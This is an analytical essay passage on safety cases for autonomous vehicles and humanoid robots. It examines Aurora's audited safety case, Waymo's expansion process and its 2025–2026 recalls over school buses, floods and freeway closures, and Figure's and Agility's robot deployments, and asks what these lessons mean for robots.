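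Removing the driver also affects safety claims unrelated to driving. When a truck stops on the shoulder, its driver must set out three warning devices behind and around it within ten minutes. A truck with no one aboard cannot do this, so its safety case loses the support for its claim that a stopped truck warns approaching traffic. Aurora proposed flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) refused the request in December 2024 because it lacked adequate monitoring, then allowed the beacons in stages. On October 7, 2026, it granted a five-year exemption to all qualifying operators. The Trucker's *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026) lists the conditions, including that the beacons come on within five minutes and that operators report, within five days, any crash involving the beacons' required use.

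Independent truckers object that a beacon is useless if it fails or if the truck is lying on its side. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) quotes the agency as replying that triangles also get knocked over or misplaced, and that it has no data suggesting beacons fail more often. That may be enough for an exemption, but it would not be enough for a safety case, where a lack of data leaves a claim unsupported. The reporting conditions are therefore the most valuable part of the decision, since they should eventually supply the missing data.

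### The audit of Aurora's safety case

Aurora (2021) published the first version of its safety case framework almost four years before its first driverless run. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) has chapters on the operating domain, testing and release decisions. In a separate account of its procedure, Aurora says it judges the evidence for each claim in turn and reports every quarter to a Safety Review Board on assumptions, limitations and open findings. An outsider can learn from these documents what Aurora thinks it has to show, but would need access to the evidence to judge whether Aurora has shown it.

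Edge Case, the consultancy formerly called Edge Case Research, had that access. It announced on June 25, 2026, that a three-month audit had found Aurora's safety case well structured, in line with industry practice and actively maintained. The auditors reviewed the structure of the whole case but only a sample of the claims, which they picked themselves. They compared the case with UL 4600 and several other standards.

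Sampling is a sensible way to audit a case too large to read in full, but it limits what auditors can conclude. If they checked 59 randomly chosen claims and found them all sound, they could be 95% confident that no more than 1 claim in 20 was unsound, but one unsound claim may be enough to invalidate the top claim. Auditors can improve on this by targeting the riskiest claims. The announcement does not give the sample size or mention any finding against Aurora, yet it states without qualification that hard facts support Aurora's safety claims.

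Edge Case is not fully independent of its client either. Aurora hired it, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on its board. Edge Case properly discloses this and says that Urmson does not choose projects or review or influence reports, but the people who wrote the report still knew he was on their board. UL 4600 would have accepted an assessor from inside Aurora, so the audit went beyond what the standard requires, but it is weaker evidence than the same audit by a company with no such tie. It also came out four weeks before the second-generation trucks, so anyone relying on it for those trucks should check whether it reviewed their version of the safety case.

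### How Waymo approves an expansion

Waymo had driven only 74,000 miles without a human driver when it described its process in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020). The process requires a "readiness determination" for every new software version, major hardware change, removal of the trained operator and significant widening of the domain. Each determination applies to one version of the system, one use and one type of vehicle. Approval for residential streets with a 25 mph limit, for example, may not extend to streets with mixed limits.

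In a new area, people first drive the cars by hand. The cars then drive themselves with a trained operator on board, and finally they run empty, at first on a small scale. Before the last step, engineers estimate how often the cars would have crashed without the operator. They can run new software against recordings of past drives, or they can drive it on public roads and simulate only the moments after an operator took over. If an operator braked for a van that pulled out, the engineers calculate whether the car would have hit the van and how badly. The second method is more credible because the new software was driving nearly all the time, but both methods depend on a model of what the van's driver would have done.

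Waymo compares the estimated crash rates with those of human drivers, giving most weight to severe crashes, and sets criteria for each domain before launch. It uses expert judgement to combine all the results into a final decision, and refers the most important safety issues to a board of its own executives. This process covers most of the steps an expansion needs. The main gap is that Webb and colleagues do not say when old evidence lapses. They present the safety case as an approach proposed elsewhere, including in UL 4600.

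Waymo later adopted the term "safety case". Francesca Favarò and colleagues at the company published an account of its safety case approach in 2023 and criteria for approving a software release in 2025. In November 2025 Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. The change matters because a reviewer can challenge the steps of a written argument but has little to check when approval rests on expert judgement over many results. Waymo's recalls show which steps a reviewer might have challenged.

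### A software release and the school buses

Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On August 20, 2025, the company finished releasing software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. No car hit anyone, but Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers file with the federal road safety regulator.

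The failed claim was that the car stays stopped until the bus withdraws its signals. The feature responsible had worked before the release. Engineers who sorted the evidence by which parts had changed would have kept the existing tests of that feature as evidence and missed the fault. Shahin and colleagues' change-impact algorithm would have caught it only if someone had recorded that the feature depended on the predictions.

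The first known case was on September 22, and the corrected software began to reach the cars on November 5, more than six weeks later. The chronology lists no restriction on driving near school buses between those dates. The cars received 12 citations during the episode.

The problem recurred after the correction. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a remote agent in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus.

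This time, the claim that failed was Webb and colleagues' statement that the system does not need remote assistance for anything safety-critical. In Austin, the system decided to pass a bus that was loading children after a remote agent answered a question, which looks safety-critical by any ordinary meaning of the term. The remote assistance programme had been audited two months earlier, but an audit against industry standards does not by itself limit how often agents give wrong answers. A safety case that relies on those answers needs a measured error rate for them.

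### Floods and closed lanes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) places the event in San Antonio. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) did not include San Antonio among the five cities it listed for Waymo's service in November 2025, so the city was probably a recent expansion, although the whole fleet had the fault.

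Detection worked here, but the claim that a car will stop safely when it meets conditions outside its domain proved false. Webb and colleagues had described that capability in 2020. Waymo first responded by shrinking the domain. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company began using weather controls and map changes on the same day to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. This was much quicker than the response to the school buses, and no new software had to pass its tests first. But the smaller domain may still have been too large, because in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas over cars entering flooded streets.

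Waymo's move onto freeways is the clearest case of an expansion that exposed a fault. Waymo opened freeway rides in California in November 2025, and the following summer it recalled the 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver.

| Dates in 2026 | Events | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six events in which cars passed ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Freeway restrictions, lifted after operational changes to improve awareness of closures |
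| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction near San Francisco | New freeway restrictions; corrected software from June 16; freeway driving resumed from June 25 |
| October 1 to November 9 | Eleven events in closed lanes | California barred the cars from its freeways on November 11; Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere |

The first two rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The last comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which draws on recall documents covering all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the autumn events. In one incident California cited, a car tried to pass highway police who were slowing traffic. The second recall announced that day concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a problem that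 already had a software fix.

The claim that the cars stay out of closed lanes failed in April, and the claim that the latest repair had fixed the problem failed in May and again in the autumn. The April repair improved the cars' awareness of closures, but in May they mishandled a line of cones in another city. A repair aimed at the last incident is a new design with no record of its own, so before returning to the freeway, an operator should have to pass tests on closures unlike those in the earlier incidents. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that California now requires Waymo to demonstrate effective corrections before the state lifts the ban. This is close to treating the return as a new expansion.

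Two of these recalls have a similar cause. In the school bus case, a rule about not obstructing others overrode the rule about staying stopped. In the May roadworks case, the car either put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of obeying the cones or failed to recognise the closure. A developer who tested each rule separately could find that both worked and miss the conflict between them.

By its own count over 170 million driverless miles, Waymo does 13 times better than human drivers on crashes involving pedestrians. That overall figure can be true even though one claim in the safety case is false, because the road workers that claim was supposed to protect are a tiny share of the people a taxi passes.

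### Humanoids at work

Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage. Agility's earlier Digits moved containers in work cells, and early access to its fenceless Digit 5 has not yet begun. Figure, another American maker, reported in November 2025 that its robots at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in over 1,250 hours of operation. Limiting the robots to one task at one kind of station was a sensible first stage, but the deployment provides little evidence about injury rates. Even if nobody was hurt, 1,250 hours is only enough to rule out a rate above about one injury in 400 hours, and the hypothetical limit for the warehouse robot was one in a million hours.

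Figure announced a centre for humanoid safety in January 2025 and promised public updates on its testing. In November its former head of product safety sued the company, claiming to have been dismissed after warning that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed the employee for poor performance. A published safety case would show how much force the company thinks its robot can exert on a person and what prevents it from doing so, though it would not settle the dispute.

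These companies differ in how much they let outsiders see.

| Company | What it has made public |
|---|---|
| Aurora | A safety case framework, a safety report and the announced result of an outside audit |
| Waymo | Its methods, its release criteria and the announced result of an outside audit |
| Agility | A statement that a safety case is in progress |
| Figure | A safety centre and plans for testing |

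Aurora and Waymo publish the structure and conclusion of their safety cases, but only they and their auditors can see most of the evidence. Agility has announced a safety case but has not yet published it. Figure's announcement was about tests, which could be used as evidence in a safety case but are not a safety case on their own.

Recorded mishaps with humanoids are mostly falls and loss of control at demonstrations. Agility said that Digit fell a couple of times in about 20 hours of live demonstrations at a trade show in 2023, which is roughly 100,000 falls per million hours. The robots have surely improved since then, but even a ten-thousandfold improvement would leave ten falls per million hours, so a safety case would have to show that nearly all of them hurt nobody.

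In 2025 a Unitree H1 humanoid hanging from a support frame thrashed so violently that it dragged the frame. Its operators said they had started a whole-body control policy while its feet were off the ground. The policy had presumably learned to balance on a floor, so the robot was outside its domain from the start. Nothing checked for ground contact before the motors came on, which a simple interlock would have done.

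### How much of this applies to robots?

The vehicle record is better evidence about how organisations handle change than about how safe a robot will be. Software updates that disrupt existing features, remote assistants who give wrong answers and fixes that address only the last incident could all occur in a warehouse. Robot operators could also copy Waymo's flood response if they can narrow the operating domain at once. Waymo owns all the cars it recalled, so it could change the whole fleet's operating domain in a day. A company that sells robots may have to persuade each customer to stop using them for a task.

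Operating experience transfers less well between robot tasks than between roads. Miles driven in Texas are reasonable evidence about driving in Arizona because both states have standardised lanes, signs and speed limits, but hours spent loading sheet metal are poor evidence about handing out medicines. Road developers can also compare their vehicles with human crash rates, while most household and warehouse tasks have no comparable count of how often people do them dangerously. Webb and colleagues found even crash rates hard to adapt to a particular domain, since crash records differ in how they grade severity and contain few of the worst events.

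Shared rules also let strangers notice a mistake. A car that passes a stopped school bus breaks a law, and in Austin cameras on the bus recorded it. If a robot leaves solvent beside a heater, it breaks no traffic law, and there may be no record of the mistake unless something catches fire. A first year without reported incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety in a warehouse than on the road, unless the operator finds another way to detect mistakes, for example by having people who do not work for the robot's developer review a random sample of its recorded tasks.

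Driving was still difficult for the cars, even with shared rules. Traffic cones and stop arms give every driver the same unmistakable instruction, yet Waymo's software sometimes ranked another consideration above them. Kitchens have no such standard markers for dangerous objects, so the developer has to write the rules, decide which one prevails when two conflict, and test those conflicts before anyone can say whether the robot has broken a rule.
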